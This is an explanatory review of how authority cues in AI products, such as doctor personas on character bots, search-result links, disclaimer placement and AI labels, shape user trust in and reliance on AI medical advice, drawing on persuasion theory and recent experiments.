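# How interface authority cues shape user trust in AI medical advice

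## Three ways people get medical advice from AI, and what counts as an authority cue

Many people now ask AI systems about their symptoms, through three kinds of product. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a chatbot built for any task, including answering health questions. A search-integrated answer is an AI-written summary that a search engine shows with its results; Google's AI Overviews are the best known. A character bot, such as those on Character.AI, is a chatbot that plays a named persona, often written by another user.

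Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, point out that people who look for health information may lack the knowledge to verify a chatbot's output, so their real decision may be whether to ask a chatbot at all. They can still judge how the answer is presented. An authority cue is any feature of an interface or answer that suggests the source is competent or official, whether or not it is. Examples include a white coat in a profile picture, a row of hospital logos, and a sentence with no hedging. Researchers have asked how much such cues change what people believe about the advice. Whether the cues change what people do is a separate question, and it matters more for their health.

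### One question in three products

Suppose a man in his fifties types "my chest feels tight after I eat, what is it?" Acid reflux is a common cause, but poor blood flow to the heart can produce the same feeling, including after a heavy meal. Sound advice therefore depends on details he has not mentioned, such as whether he also feels the tightness when he climbs stairs, or whether it spreads to his arm or jaw.

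In a general-purpose assistant, he types this into the same box he used yesterday for a letter to his landlord. The screen shows a product's brand name. The reply is a few fluent paragraphs addressed to him, typically with a list of likely causes and another of warning signs. It may include links if the assistant searched the web, but often it has none. A short notice is always displayed near the box, and Zhou and colleagues give "AI can make mistakes" as the usual kind. The notice is the same whether he asks about his chest or his landlord. He can ask as many further questions as he likes, and the assistant can ask him about the stairs, but it won't necessarily do so.

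If he types the same words into Google, he may not think of this as consulting an AI. The AI Overview appears automatically at the top of the results, and users can scroll past it but cannot turn it off, according to *Google Search*, a July 2026 risk assessment by the child-safety organisation Common Sense Media, which used test accounts for minors. A label normally identifies the AI Overview, but Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews*, reported in October that the label was missing from some desktop pages while the mobile versions still had it.

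According to Budaraju's (2026) announcement for Google, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, links appear throughout this product's answers, right beside the text they relate to, and on desktop, resting the cursor on one shows a preview with the site's name or page title. The same update added previews of forum and social media posts, with the creator's name or handle. So the man may see a hospital's page and a stranger's story about heartburn in the same answer.

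The medical disclaimer (a short standing notice that the AI may be wrong or is not a doctor) is much harder to find. A Guardian investigation of February 2026, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, found no disclaimer on the summary that users see first. The disclaimer appeared only after users clicked "Show more", below the extra text and in smaller, lighter type. It advised them to "consult a professional" and warned of mistakes. Google did not dispute the placement, but its spokesperson said the overviews often recommend medical attention within the summary itself, when appropriate.

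The first answer in search is based only on the ten words he typed, because he gets the overview without being asked any questions. In January 2026 Google's *Just ask anything* introduced follow-up questions that lead from an overview into AI Mode, a chat interface inside the search engine that is much like a general-purpose assistant. A small change in wording can also determine whether he gets an overview at all. Gizmodo (2026) reported that Google had withdrawn its summaries for two queries about normal liver test results after the Guardian found misleading information in them.

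On a character-bot site, he first chooses a character to talk to, such as "Dr Ellen, heart specialist" (an imaginary example). The chat has a portrait in a white coat at the top and opens with a greeting in a doctor's voice before he types anything. Writing such a persona doesn't require a medical licence. The replies are in the first person, as if from a doctor, so they may include questions about when the pain began or a remark about long years on the ward. Links are unusual and would break the illusion. Even if the site posts a notice that its characters are fictional, the replies imply the opposite. The product is designed for conversation, and of the three screens this one looks most like a consultation.

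### Four groups of cues

Some cues on these screens indicate who is giving the advice. The name "Dr Ellen" is the clearest example, but brand names and the "AI Overview" label also do this. The label at least shows readers that no clinician wrote the text. Without it, the advice appears to come from Google.

Other cues concern what backs the answer: links, site names, site icons and badges. How much backing they represent depends on how they were added. According to a Google document summarised in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026), the model receives snippets from ranked search results and may run related searches. It composes the answer from what it found, then links to pages that support the answer. The choice of links also takes account of page layout and the diversity of sources. A link therefore means that an automated system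 matched a page to a passage, and a doctor may not have reviewed either. Badges can mean even less. The "Preferred" label described in Android Central's *Google is giving a big credibility upgrade to AI overviews in Search* marks publishers that the user has selected.

The third group is display cues, which work without making any claim in words. They include position on the page, type size, and what a reader sees before and after a click. Sonali Sharma, a Stanford researcher quoted in the Irish Examiner piece, thinks a single summary at the top of the page reassures users and discourages further searching. This is an expert's interpretation of the design, and only an experiment can show whether users behave that way.

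The last group of authority cues is wording, which includes confident phrasing, technical vocabulary, exact percentages and a sympathetic manner. Common Sense Media found that Google's two AI features presented right and wrong answers with the same confidence.

A cue may be warranted or unwarranted. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes this distinction in research on automation, where trust is warranted when the system's actual trustworthiness causes it. A rough test for cues is whether they appear more often with good advice than with bad. A confident tone that accompanies both equally fails because it doesn't help users tell them apart. "Dr" in front of a character's name also fails, since anyone can type it. A link to a cardiology clinic passes when the clinic's page supports the sentence beside it. But the link looks the same when the page is about something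 else, so users have to open it to find out.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

The standard definitions of trust and reliance come from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that grew out of work on autopilots and industrial control systems. It defines trust as an attitude, the belief that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. For medical advice, this means believing that a source will give sound advice. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the advice or adopting the source's answer. Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it.

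People can follow advice from a source they distrust, or reject advice from one they trust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that the advice is the best option available. The man with the tight chest may distrust chatbots and take an antacid anyway, because it is midnight and the surgery is shut. He may also trust his assistant in general but reject this particular answer, because his father had a heart attack at the same age.

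Overreliance is following advice that is wrong. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the reliability of the advice. Lee and See add resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes better performance from worse. Resolution is poor when large differences in performance produce only small differences in trust. An interface that presents every answer in the same layout and tone gives users little to help them tell better answers from worse ones.

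This is why an average trust score is so uninformative. For each product in the invented figures below, 100 users each ask one health question, and 80 get correct advice and 20 get wrong advice.

| Invented product | Average trust (1 to 5) | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Followed the advice, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.7 | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 80 |
| B | 3.7 | 76 of 80 (95%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 80 |
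| C | 2.8 | 32 of 80 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 40 |

A and B would score the same on a trust survey and on a count of how often users followed the advice, yet A misled four times as many people. B's average trust rating of 3.7 could combine 4.1 from users who got right advice with 2.1 from users who got wrong advice, while A's users gave 3.7 in both cases. Product C might be A with an alarming warning added. The warning halves the number of people misled, from 16 to 8, but raises the number who ignore sound advice from 16 to 48. If the sound advice was to call an ambulance, C could easily be the most dangerous of the three.

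*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* criticizes the literature for treating how much people rely on AI and how well they decide as the same thing. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 studies that used participants' behavior to measure over-reliance, under-reliance or something similar. They excluded several others that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, which suits a question about the public fairly well, though it would be a weakness in a study of radiologists.

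Sorting advice into right and wrong doesn't account for what people had decided before they saw it. Someone who had already decided to go to hospital has not relied on an assistant that then recommends it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have participants decide, see the advice, and decide again, and they discard the cases in which the advice matched the first decision. This leaves two rates, both of which a good interface would raise: the share of people who were wrong at first, received right advice and switched to it, and the share who were right at first, received wrong advice and kept their decision.

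### How researchers measure trust in health advice

Most studies measure trust by asking people about it. *The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale and Short Version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2025) presents the questionnaire closest to this subject. The TAIGHA scale has five trust items and five distrust items, all answered on a five-point scale, and each set covers both thoughts and feelings. The trust items include "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice," and the distrust items include "I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks."

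A language model drafted 60 candidate items. Software cut them to 28 by removing near-duplicates and unstable items, and ratings from ten experts narrowed those to ten. Thirty lay readers then judged whether the wording was clear. The researchers tested the questionnaire on 385 people in the UK. Each person read one of 27 patient cases and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment in the next few days, and waiting at home. They then saw AI-generated advice on the case, chose again, and filled in the questionnaire.

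Answers to the questionnaire's items correlate well with one another, but the link to behaviour is weaker. Among participants whose first choice differed from the AI's, the trust score correlated at 0.37 with switching to the AI's choice (0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one). Squaring 0.37 shows that trust accounted for about 14% of the variation in switching. Scores on an older, more general trust questionnaire correlated with switching at 0.26. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a similar correlation from another experiment, which used a different questionnaire. People's self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations.

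Kopka and colleagues urge researchers to record behaviour alongside trust wherever they can. But their own behavioural measure counts any switch towards the AI's advice, whether or not the advice was right, so a user of either product A or product B could score highly. The participants were also making decisions for a hypothetical patient, without the fear that symptoms of their own might cause.

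### From a followed answer to expected harm

Overreliance does damage only when several things coincide, and a simple product keeps them apart:

expected harm = number of uses × chance of a harmful error × chance that the user follows it × severity

A harmful error is an answer that could hurt someone who acted on it. Surveys help estimate the number of uses, audits of real products the error rate, and experiments the chance that people follow the advice. Case reports show how severe the outcome can be, though not how often it happens. Authority cues mainly affect the chance that people follow the advice, but they may also increase the number of uses if people return to a source that looks official. Multiplying these terms leaves out the benefits of correct advice and the harm to people in product C who ignored it.

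The terms may depend on one another, in which case multiplying their averages gives a badly wrong estimate of harm. In an invented set of 1,000 questions, 900 are routine and 100 are difficult. For the routine questions, 1% of answers contain a harmful error, users follow 30% of those errors, and each error followed does 1 unit of harm. For the difficult questions, the figures are 20%, 80% and 10 units. Expected harm is 2.7 units from the routine questions and 160 from the difficult ones, about 163 in total. Multiplying 1,000 by the averages across all the questions (2.9%, 35% and 1.9 units) gives only about 19.

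There is some reason to expect this kind of dependence. Raees and Papangelis report that people who lack expertise in a task rely more heavily on AI advice, especially as the task gets more complex, and the advice is plausibly wrong more often on complex questions. But people over-rely less when a correct answer is worth a lot to them. A question about a tight chest after dinner is both complex and high-stakes, so only evidence on health questions can show which effect is stronger there.

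These terms are hard to estimate for real products. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) argues that when AI guidance causes harm, no record of it exists outside the platform and users have no channel for reporting it. The companies hold logs of the questions and answers, but even those logs usually end before the user acts on the advice, for example by taking an antacid or calling an ambulance.

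## What theory predicts about trusting a source one cannot check

The man with the tight chest can't tell from an answer alone whether reflux or his heart is the more likely cause, because that would take medical training and probably a test or two. He can still judge whoever is giving the advice, which is often sensible, since people follow cardiologists without reading cardiology. Psychologists have studied this way of judging for more than seventy years. Their theories predate today's chatbots but make fairly definite predictions about which cues should change people's minds.

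### Expertise, trustworthiness and an experiment from 1951

Source credibility is how expert and how trustworthy an audience believes a source to be. A source can have one quality without the other. A drug company's chemist may know a pill well but have a reason to oversell it, while a patient's sister may mean well but not know the dose. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, call the two parts competence and benevolence. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, divide trust into ability, benevolence and integrity, where integrity means keeping to acceptable principles.

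*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports the classic experiment, run on history students at Yale. The students first gave their opinions and rated a long list of sources in what looked like an ordinary opinion survey. Five days later they read a booklet of four short articles on current controversies, including whether antihistamines should stay on sale without a prescription. Students who read the same version of an article saw identical text, but the source named at the end varied. The antihistamine article was attributed either to the "New England Journal of Biology and Medicine", which 95% of students had rated trustworthy, or to a mass-circulation picture magazine, which 6% had rated trustworthy.

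When the article carried a trusted name, a net 23.0% of opinions moved towards its position (those that moved towards it minus those that moved away), compared with 6.6% when the name was distrusted. The gap varied by topic, from 36 points for an article on atomic submarines to 9 for one on antihistamines. For an article on the future of cinemas, the distrusted gossip columnist produced a slightly larger net shift than *Fortune* magazine. The name affected whether students accepted what they read, but they learned the facts equally well from both kinds of source, averaging about 3.3 correct answers out of four.

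Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had dropped by 10.7 points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, leaving them 12.3 and 14.0 points above where they started. Hovland and Weiss call the delayed rise a "sleeper effect". They argue that readers at first reject the content because of who wrote it, but later remember the content without thinking of the source, even if they could still name it when asked. Someone who dismisses a character bot's tip about a supplement might half believe it a month later. The effect matters less for a symptom like chest tightness, when people decide what to do within hours.

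The main analysis used only the 61 students who attended all three sessions, and they read the articles they were given, whereas people choose their own chatbots. The experiment also had no neutral source, so Hovland and Weiss couldn't tell whether a trusted source makes an article more persuasive or a distrusted one makes it less so, though they leaned towards the second explanation. If they were right, putting a credential on an AI product that nobody distrusts would have a smaller effect than the 16-point average gap suggests. Their ratings didn't separate expertise from trustworthiness. The submarine article carried the name of either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, and American students in 1951 could have thought Oppenheimer both more expert and more trustworthy.

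### When cues outweigh arguments

Psychologists later developed theories to explain why the source matters so much in some cases and hardly at all in others. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, describe two routes by which a message can change someone's mind. The person either thinks carefully about the arguments (the central route) or responds to a simple cue, such as an expert or attractive source (the peripheral route). The less motivated or able the person is to think the message through, the more cues matter relative to arguments. Chaiken (1980) makes a similar distinction between systematic processing, which weighs the content, and heuristic processing, which applies a rule of thumb such as "experts can be trusted".

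Experiments on students support the prediction about motivation. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, varied the strength of the arguments, the source, and how much the issue affected the reader. According to a textbook summary of their data, Macmillan's *Effect of persuasive arguments on attitude under various experimental conditions*, the arguments had more impact than the source when the issue affected readers personally, and less when it did not. Chaiken varied how likable the communicator was. Students with little at stake were more persuaded by one argument from a likable person than by five from an unlikable one. Students with more at stake were slightly more persuaded by the unlikable person's five arguments.

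These experiments varied how much students cared, so they offer limited reassurance about a frightened patient, who cares a great deal but lacks the knowledge to judge the answer. Petty and Cacioppo say that a highly motivated person who can't judge a message may have to rely on cues such as source credibility. Fear should make the man read the whole answer. He can check the parts that need no training, such as whether the listed symptoms match his own, but he can't check whether the absence of arm pain makes a heart problem unlikely.

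Petty and Cacioppo also hold that attitudes based on cues fade sooner and predict behaviour less well than attitudes based on arguments. A badge that raises trust ratings might therefore change behaviour less than one would expect from the ratings.

Petty and Cacioppo acknowledge that in past studies expert sources sometimes increased persuasion, sometimes had no effect and sometimes reduced it. Their model allows the same feature to act as a cue, as an argument or as a reason to think harder, so a researcher can explain almost any result afterwards, which makes the theory hard to test. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) reject the division between two routes to persuasion and propose a single one. Their view has some merit, because "a cardiologist wrote this" is itself a reason to believe a claim about chest pain, and for most readers it is the best reason available. On either view, the source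 should matter more to readers who know less medicine.

### A cue has to be noticed

A cue can't influence someone who never notices it. *Prominence-Interpretation Theory* (Fogg, 2003) therefore treats an element's effect on credibility as the product of its prominence (the chance that a user notices it) and its interpretation (the value the user then puts on it). The theory accounts for two findings about privacy policies that seemed to conflict. When researchers asked people by telephone, a site's privacy policy appeared to be a key element in its credibility, but when people visited and judged real websites, the policy made virtually no difference because they almost never noticed it. The study of real websites, *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?* (Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues, 2002), found that participants' comments mentioned the look of the design more often than anything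 else, in 46.1% of cases.

The distinction between noticing a cue and interpreting it also applies to disclaimers. Suppose one user in ten notices a disclaimer, and those who do lower their trust by a full point on a five-point scale. Average trust falls by 0.1. It would also fall by 0.1 if everyone noticed the disclaimer but nearly everyone disregarded it. A designer would need larger type in the first case and different words in the second, but the average alone doesn't show which case applies. An experiment that puts the disclaimer in the middle of the screen tests only how users interpret it, because the placement ensures that they notice it.

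Fogg thinks the user's involvement may be the strongest influence on prominence, and gives a critical health problem as an example. Involved users notice more. In one experiment, typing errors hurt a page's credibility more when readers badly needed the information. So the man may notice a warning that he missed when he was writing to his landlord. But he has seen that warning many times by now. Fogg lists the user's experience among the influences on prominence but doesn't discuss notices that people see every day, so the idea that people stop noticing them is an extra assumption.

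### The MAIN model and the machine heuristic

*The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) applies heuristics, or rules of thumb, to digital media. MAIN stands for four kinds of technological capability, which are modality (text, sound or pictures), agency (who or what appears to be the source), interactivity and navigability. Each capability supplies cues, and a cue triggers a rule of thumb that leads the person to judge the content's quality and, from that, its credibility. This happens only if the cue is present when the person decides and the rule comes readily to mind and seems relevant to the decision.

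Several of Sundar's rules apply closely to the screens of AI products. An official or expert label triggers the authority heuristic. Human-like features such as a voice or a personality trigger the social presence heuristic, which leads people to treat a program as if it were a person. Search engine users tend to treat the first few results as the most important, a habit that Sundar thinks may come from reading newspapers. He also expects a page full of links to gain credibility because its claims seem easy to check, even if nobody checks them.

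The best known of these rules is the machine heuristic, the belief that machines are more objective and accurate than humans. Sundar bases it partly on an experiment he ran with Clifford Nass. Participants rated identical online news stories higher in quality when they thought a computer had selected them than when they thought news editors had. The heuristic is distinct from automation bias, which is a behaviour, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

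The task in that experiment differs considerably from giving medical advice. The computer had supposedly chosen stories. Readers mainly want that choice to be unbiased, and they may suspect an editor of political slant more readily than they would a doctor. The model's flexibility is also a problem. A new feature can trigger a rule that makes the product seem better ("it's cool") or worse ("it's all bells and whistles"), and Sundar's chapter describes dozens of rules. Researchers can test the model only if they state beforehand which rule they expect a cue to trigger.

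### Which cues deserve to work

These theories describe what leads people to trust a source, whether or not they should. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) sets three conditions for a warranted cue. The maker must use the cue truthfully. The cue must be relevant, meaning it reflects the system's ability, the intentions behind the system or the soundness of its process. It must also lead its intended users to calibrated trust. Calibration depends on the audience, so a cue can be warranted for a doctor but not for a patient.

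Their example is an imaginary symptom checker with two users, a primary care doctor called Jessie and a patient called Eric. Jessie can judge how good the app is by comparing its diagnoses with her own. Eric can't, so he may believe a diagnosis because a machine produced it or because it matches what he already suspected. An explanation of which symptoms led to the diagnosis also helps Jessie judge the app, but Eric may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. This is a problem for general-purpose assistants, because their answers to health questions consist largely of explanation.

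For Eric, Liao and Sundar favour cues such as the doctor's ratings of the app's past diagnoses and a certificate from a review board. In their example, the board belongs to the company that makes the app, and they assume that the company is honest. Without that assumption, Eric can't tell whether the certificate means anything. To deal with dishonest makers, they favour "expensive" cues, which a maker can't display convincingly without real investment. The idea comes from evolutionary biology, where a signal stays reliable if it is too hard to send for those who lack the quality it signals. An independent audit requires that kind of investment, unlike typing "Dr". Liao and Sundar concede that expensive cues favour large companies.

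Gulati and Oliver (2026) put linguistic fluency first among the things that make people trust chatbots, followed by human-like language and empathy, quick and consistent replies, and ease of use. Their paper, *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argues from earlier research and reports no new experiment. A clear page about angina used to come, usually, from a writer who knew something about angina, but a language model can produce right and wrong answers equally smoothly. Fluency is therefore a much weaker sign of knowledge than it was, which helps to explain why it misleads users. They get few chances to stop relying on it because they seldom find out which answers were wrong.

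Not every cue raises general trust, however. Mao and colleagues showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant beside a post. For some, the assistant offered only a summary, and for others it also offered topic tags and a fact-check. Some also saw a short rationale for its output. People who saw three functions concluded that the assistant could do more things, but they did not reliably find it more intelligent, able, principled or benevolent. The rationale did not reliably raise perceived intelligence either. The encounter was brief and had no medical stakes, but the result is a reason to predict a cue's specific effects, such as on perceived expertise, before predicting a general rise in trust.

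### Predictions for the three products

The table gives one set of predictions that follows from these theories, with results that would count against each.

| Product | Cue | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character bot | "Dr" in the name | Users rate its expertise higher; perceived goodwill changes less | Expertise ratings are the same without the title |
| Character bot | Portrait, greeting, sympathetic manner | Users rate its goodwill higher; perceived expertise changes less | Expertise rises as much as goodwill |
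| Search-integrated answer | Links beside the text | Trust rises even among users who open none of them | Trust rises only among users who open them |
| Search-integrated answer | Place at the top of the page | Users adopt the answer more often than the same text lower down | Users who see both positions adopt it equally often |
| General-purpose assistant | Small notice under every chat | Most users don't notice it, and average trust hardly changes | Most users recall it, or trust clearly falls |
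| General-purpose assistant | Fluent, confident wording | Trust rises as much for wrong answers as for right ones | Trust rises mainly for right answers |

The prediction about the title has the longest history, but it depends on how users see the site. Someone who treats "Dr Ellen" as a game may find her title irrelevant, in which case Sundar's third condition fails. A test of the prediction therefore needs users who arrive with a real symptom.

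A stricter prediction about links is that they should raise trust even when the linked page is about something else, if they work only by making the text look open to checking. An experimenter can test this by swapping the linked pages while leaving the screen unchanged. Liao and Sundar recommend this kind of test for any cue, in which the experimenter changes the quality of what the cue refers to and checks whether trust changes with it.

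For all three products, cues about the source should have larger effects on people who know less medicine. A study of both nurses and laypeople could test this, and equal effects would be a problem for the dual-process account in particular.

The theories disagree about how high stakes affect a reader. Petty and Cacioppo expect a worried person to think harder about the arguments, as far as ability allows, and Fogg expects that person to notice more of the screen, including any warnings. Landrum and colleagues cite research on risk in which people who face severe or uncertain consequences rely more on gut reactions. The man's fear could make him read either more or less carefully.

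### Whether an AI label raises or lowers trust

Theories conflict most sharply over the effect of telling users that an answer comes from an AI. Under the machine heuristic, the label should raise trust because software has no pride to protect and doesn't get tired. If trust depends on benevolence, the label should lower it, because software can't care what happens to the patient and has no licence to lose. Landrum and colleagues recorded both expectations before collecting their data. They predicted that people would see a human nurse as more competent and more benevolent than an AI, but would see the AI as less biased on a morally sensitive question about egg freezing.

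Both effects could occur at once. If a label raised perceived impartiality by 0.4 points and lowered perceived care by 0.4, a questionnaire that averaged the two would show no effect. Finding no difference on a single trust score is therefore weak evidence that people ignore the label.

The balance may also depend on the question. Sundar expects the machine heuristic to help where users want objectivity, and social presence to help with emotional matters. Users should then trust advice labeled as AI more when they ask whether two drugs interact than when they ask how to live with a frightening diagnosis.

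The effect of an AI label also depends on what the AI is compared with. In the news experiment it was compared with an editor, but in medicine the alternative is often a doctor or nurse, whom most people trust a good deal. A label that lowers trust relative to a nurse might still raise it relative to an anonymous forum post. People who distrust doctors may also find a machine's apparent neutrality more attractive than other people do. Landrum and colleagues measured medical scepticism for this reason, but did not predict the direction of its effect.

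Sundar suggests that the social presence and machine heuristics can "toggle", so that a program seems less objective when it seems like a person. Reminding users that a character bot such as "Dr Ellen" is software might then make it seem less caring but make its medical claims seem more objective, and users could end up trusting its advice as much as before.

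## Experiments on who is said to be speaking: doctor, nurse, chatbot or persona

Showing people the same kind of advice under different names is the most direct way to test whether an AI label raises or lowers trust. Landrum and colleagues did this in July 2025 with 1,502 US adults. One group read advice from "Nurse Dobson", a registered nurse replying through an online patient portal. A second group read advice from an "AI nurse", described as custom-trained on medical data to simulate a health professional. A third read advice from ChatGPT, described as a general-purpose system not built for clinical use.

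### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

Each participant read three conversations between an invented patient and the assigned source. One patient asked whether to eat eggs while trying to lower their cholesterol, another whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and a third whether to freeze their eggs to have children later. For the first two questions, the advice was either what most people would expect or something accurate but surprising. For chest discomfort, the expected advice was to seek emergency care at once, and the surprising advice was to treat acid reflux, because the patient's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

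Across the diet and chest questions, participants rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at 3.53 out of 5, the AI nurse's at 3.13 and ChatGPT's at 3.21. The difference between the two AI sources could easily be due to chance. Participants also rated, on a four-point scale, whether the patient should take the advice. The human nurse again scored highest, but by a smaller margin, with 3.36 against 3.20 for the AI nurse and 3.22 for ChatGPT.

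Whether people expected the advice mattered about as much as who gave it. Expected advice scored 3.46 for credibility and surprising advice 3.12, a gap of 0.34. On whether the patient should take the advice, the gap was 0.28, nearly twice the effect of the source. The gap was wider for chest discomfort than for diet. It was about the same whoever gave the advice, so naming a nurse as the source helped surprising advice no more than expected advice. For chest discomfort, doubting surprising advice is the cautious response, because the surprising answer was the reassuring one. But the same tendency would also lead people to accept bad advice that matches what they already think. The experiment couldn't measure this because all its advice was accurate.

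At the end, participants rated the sources on seven-point scales. The human nurse scored 5.6 for competence, against 4.82 for the AI nurse and 4.88 for ChatGPT. For benevolence, the scores were 5.39, 4.76 and 4.81. The human nurse's lead was slightly larger for competence than for benevolence, perhaps partly because the benevolence questions asked about bias and telling the whole story, and so measured honesty more than kindness. The AI sources did not show the predicted advantage on perceived bias about egg freezing, but most participants saw no political bias in any version, which left little room for an advantage.

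The AI nurse had no advantage over ChatGPT, contrary to the expectation that a specialist label works as a credential. Landrum and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may benefit from being familiar, and note that no participant saw the two AI sources side by side. Earlier experiments had mixed results. Boumans, Cramer and colleagues (2025) summarise two of them in *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups*. In one, forty students found a health voice assistant more trustworthy when it was labelled "specialist" than when it was labelled "generalist". In the other, with 260 participants, a health chatbot's apparent expertise did not affect whether people intended to use it.

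The specialist label did seem to matter to people who are sceptical of medicine. Landrum's team measured scepticism with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". The more strongly participants agreed, the more competent they found the AI nurse, with a correlation of 0.18. Scepticism had no such link with ratings of ChatGPT's competence. Sceptics also found the human nurse less benevolent, though their lower rating of her competence was not statistically significant on its own. The researchers think the AI nurse appeals to sceptics because it seems to have medical knowledge without belonging to the medical establishment. This is plausible, but the analysis was exploratory and a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in ratings. If the finding holds up, a medical label on an AI would most influence the people least inclined to check its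 advice with a doctor.

All of these results come from people who knew who was supposed to be speaking, because the researchers removed anyone who failed to identify the source in an attention check from the survey and deleted their answers. In a real product, some users would overlook the source, so the nurse's advantage would probably be smaller. The cases were also hypothetical.

### Judging answers without knowing the source

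Results are very different when the label is removed. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patients' questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online medical service, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI answers high in accuracy and 44% low. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so these figures don't describe current models. The researchers then pooled 30 doctors' answers, 30 accurate AI answers and 30 inaccurate ones, and ran three experiments with about 100 people in each. Every participant judged ten answers from the pool.

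In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for accurate AI answers and 50% for inaccurate ones, no better than chance. They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

In the second experiment, people rated the answers without being told the source. On a five-point scale, they rated the trustworthiness of accurate AI answers at 4.26, inaccurate AI answers at 4.06 and doctors' answers at 3.85. Only the difference between accurate AI answers and doctors' answers was statistically reliable. Participants said they were about equally likely to follow all three kinds. Inaccurate AI answers were rated only 0.2 points lower than accurate ones, an example of the poor resolution that Lee and See describe.

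Two details make the result less alarming. An answer counted as inaccurate even if three of the four physicians said it was "maybe" accurate and the fourth said "yes", so some of these answers may have been vague or incomplete without being dangerous. The doctors' answers were also short forum replies, some with several typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand than the AI's, so many people may simply have preferred clearer writing. The AI would compare less favorably with a doctor who had more time to write or who spoke to the patient in person.

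The finding about readers has aged least. Current assistants make fewer mistakes than GPT-3 did, but that doesn't help a layperson spot the ones that remain. Shekar and colleagues used single answers of around 45 words, and they acknowledge that a conversation with follow-up questions could produce different judgements.

In the third experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI assistance. The labels had little effect on most ratings. The "doctor" label did increase trust in accurate AI answers, but it had no clear effect on trust in inaccurate ones. These results don't establish that a false credential increases trust only in good advice. Only about 33 people saw each label, and finding a clear effect for accurate answers but not for inaccurate ones doesn't show that the two effects differ.

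Physicians reacted to labels too. Six who didn't know the source of the answers rated the AI's answers and the doctors' about equally, while three who did know rated the AI's answers lower for accuracy, strength and completeness. The two groups contained different physicians, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the raters.

### Why AI text scores well unlabelled and badly labelled

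Larger studies confirm that labelling medical advice as AI-generated lowers its ratings. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, gave 2,280 people in two studies identical medical advice and varied only its supposed source. Participants found the advice less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when they believed it came from an AI rather than a physician. Advice attributed to a physician working with an AI was rated lower in the same ways.

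The penalty also extends to doctors who use AI for other work. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated a physician who was described either with no mention of AI or as using it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Willingness to book an appointment averaged 3.61 points with no mention of AI, 3.32 for administrative use, 3.16 for diagnosis and 3.15 for treatment. Participants also saw the physician who used AI as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathic in all three cases.

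Shekar's readers seemed to like AI answers at least as much as doctors' answers, but readers in these studies gave lower ratings to advice attributed to AI. The results are compatible because the experiments compared different things. Shekar's second experiment compared two texts without naming their sources, while Reis and colleagues kept the text the same and changed the source it was attributed to. People can prefer the way an AI writes and still distrust the idea of AI advice.

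Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) found both effects in one experiment. They took health questions that certified professionals had answered and had GPT-4 write answers of similar length. Each of 142 participants read six answers, all from professionals or all from GPT-4. Three were labelled "human professionals" and three "AI", regardless of who wrote them. Average trust on a five-point scale was as follows:

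| Who really wrote the answer | Labelled "human professionals" | Labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| GPT-4 | 4.07 | 3.87 |

Under either label, readers trusted GPT-4's text slightly more than the professionals', by 0.06 or 0.11 points. Labeling a text as AI-written lowered its score by 0.25 or 0.20 points, so the label mattered more than the text. With accurate labels, the professionals scored higher, at 4.01 to 3.87. The same readers could therefore appear to prefer AI or humans, depending on whether the experimenter told them who wrote each text.

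The design probably exaggerates the effect of the label, because each person saw both labels in turn and could easily guess that the labels mattered. About 91% of participants were under 35. Sun and colleagues kept only GPT-4 answers without harmful content, so the experiment can't show how a label affects trust in bad advice. Participants' comments suggest that some were judging where the knowledge came from. One trusted professionals more because they had learned facts in school, whereas an AI had learned from many online sources, some of them wrong. Others thought that access to more research made the AI more knowledgeable than any single expert.

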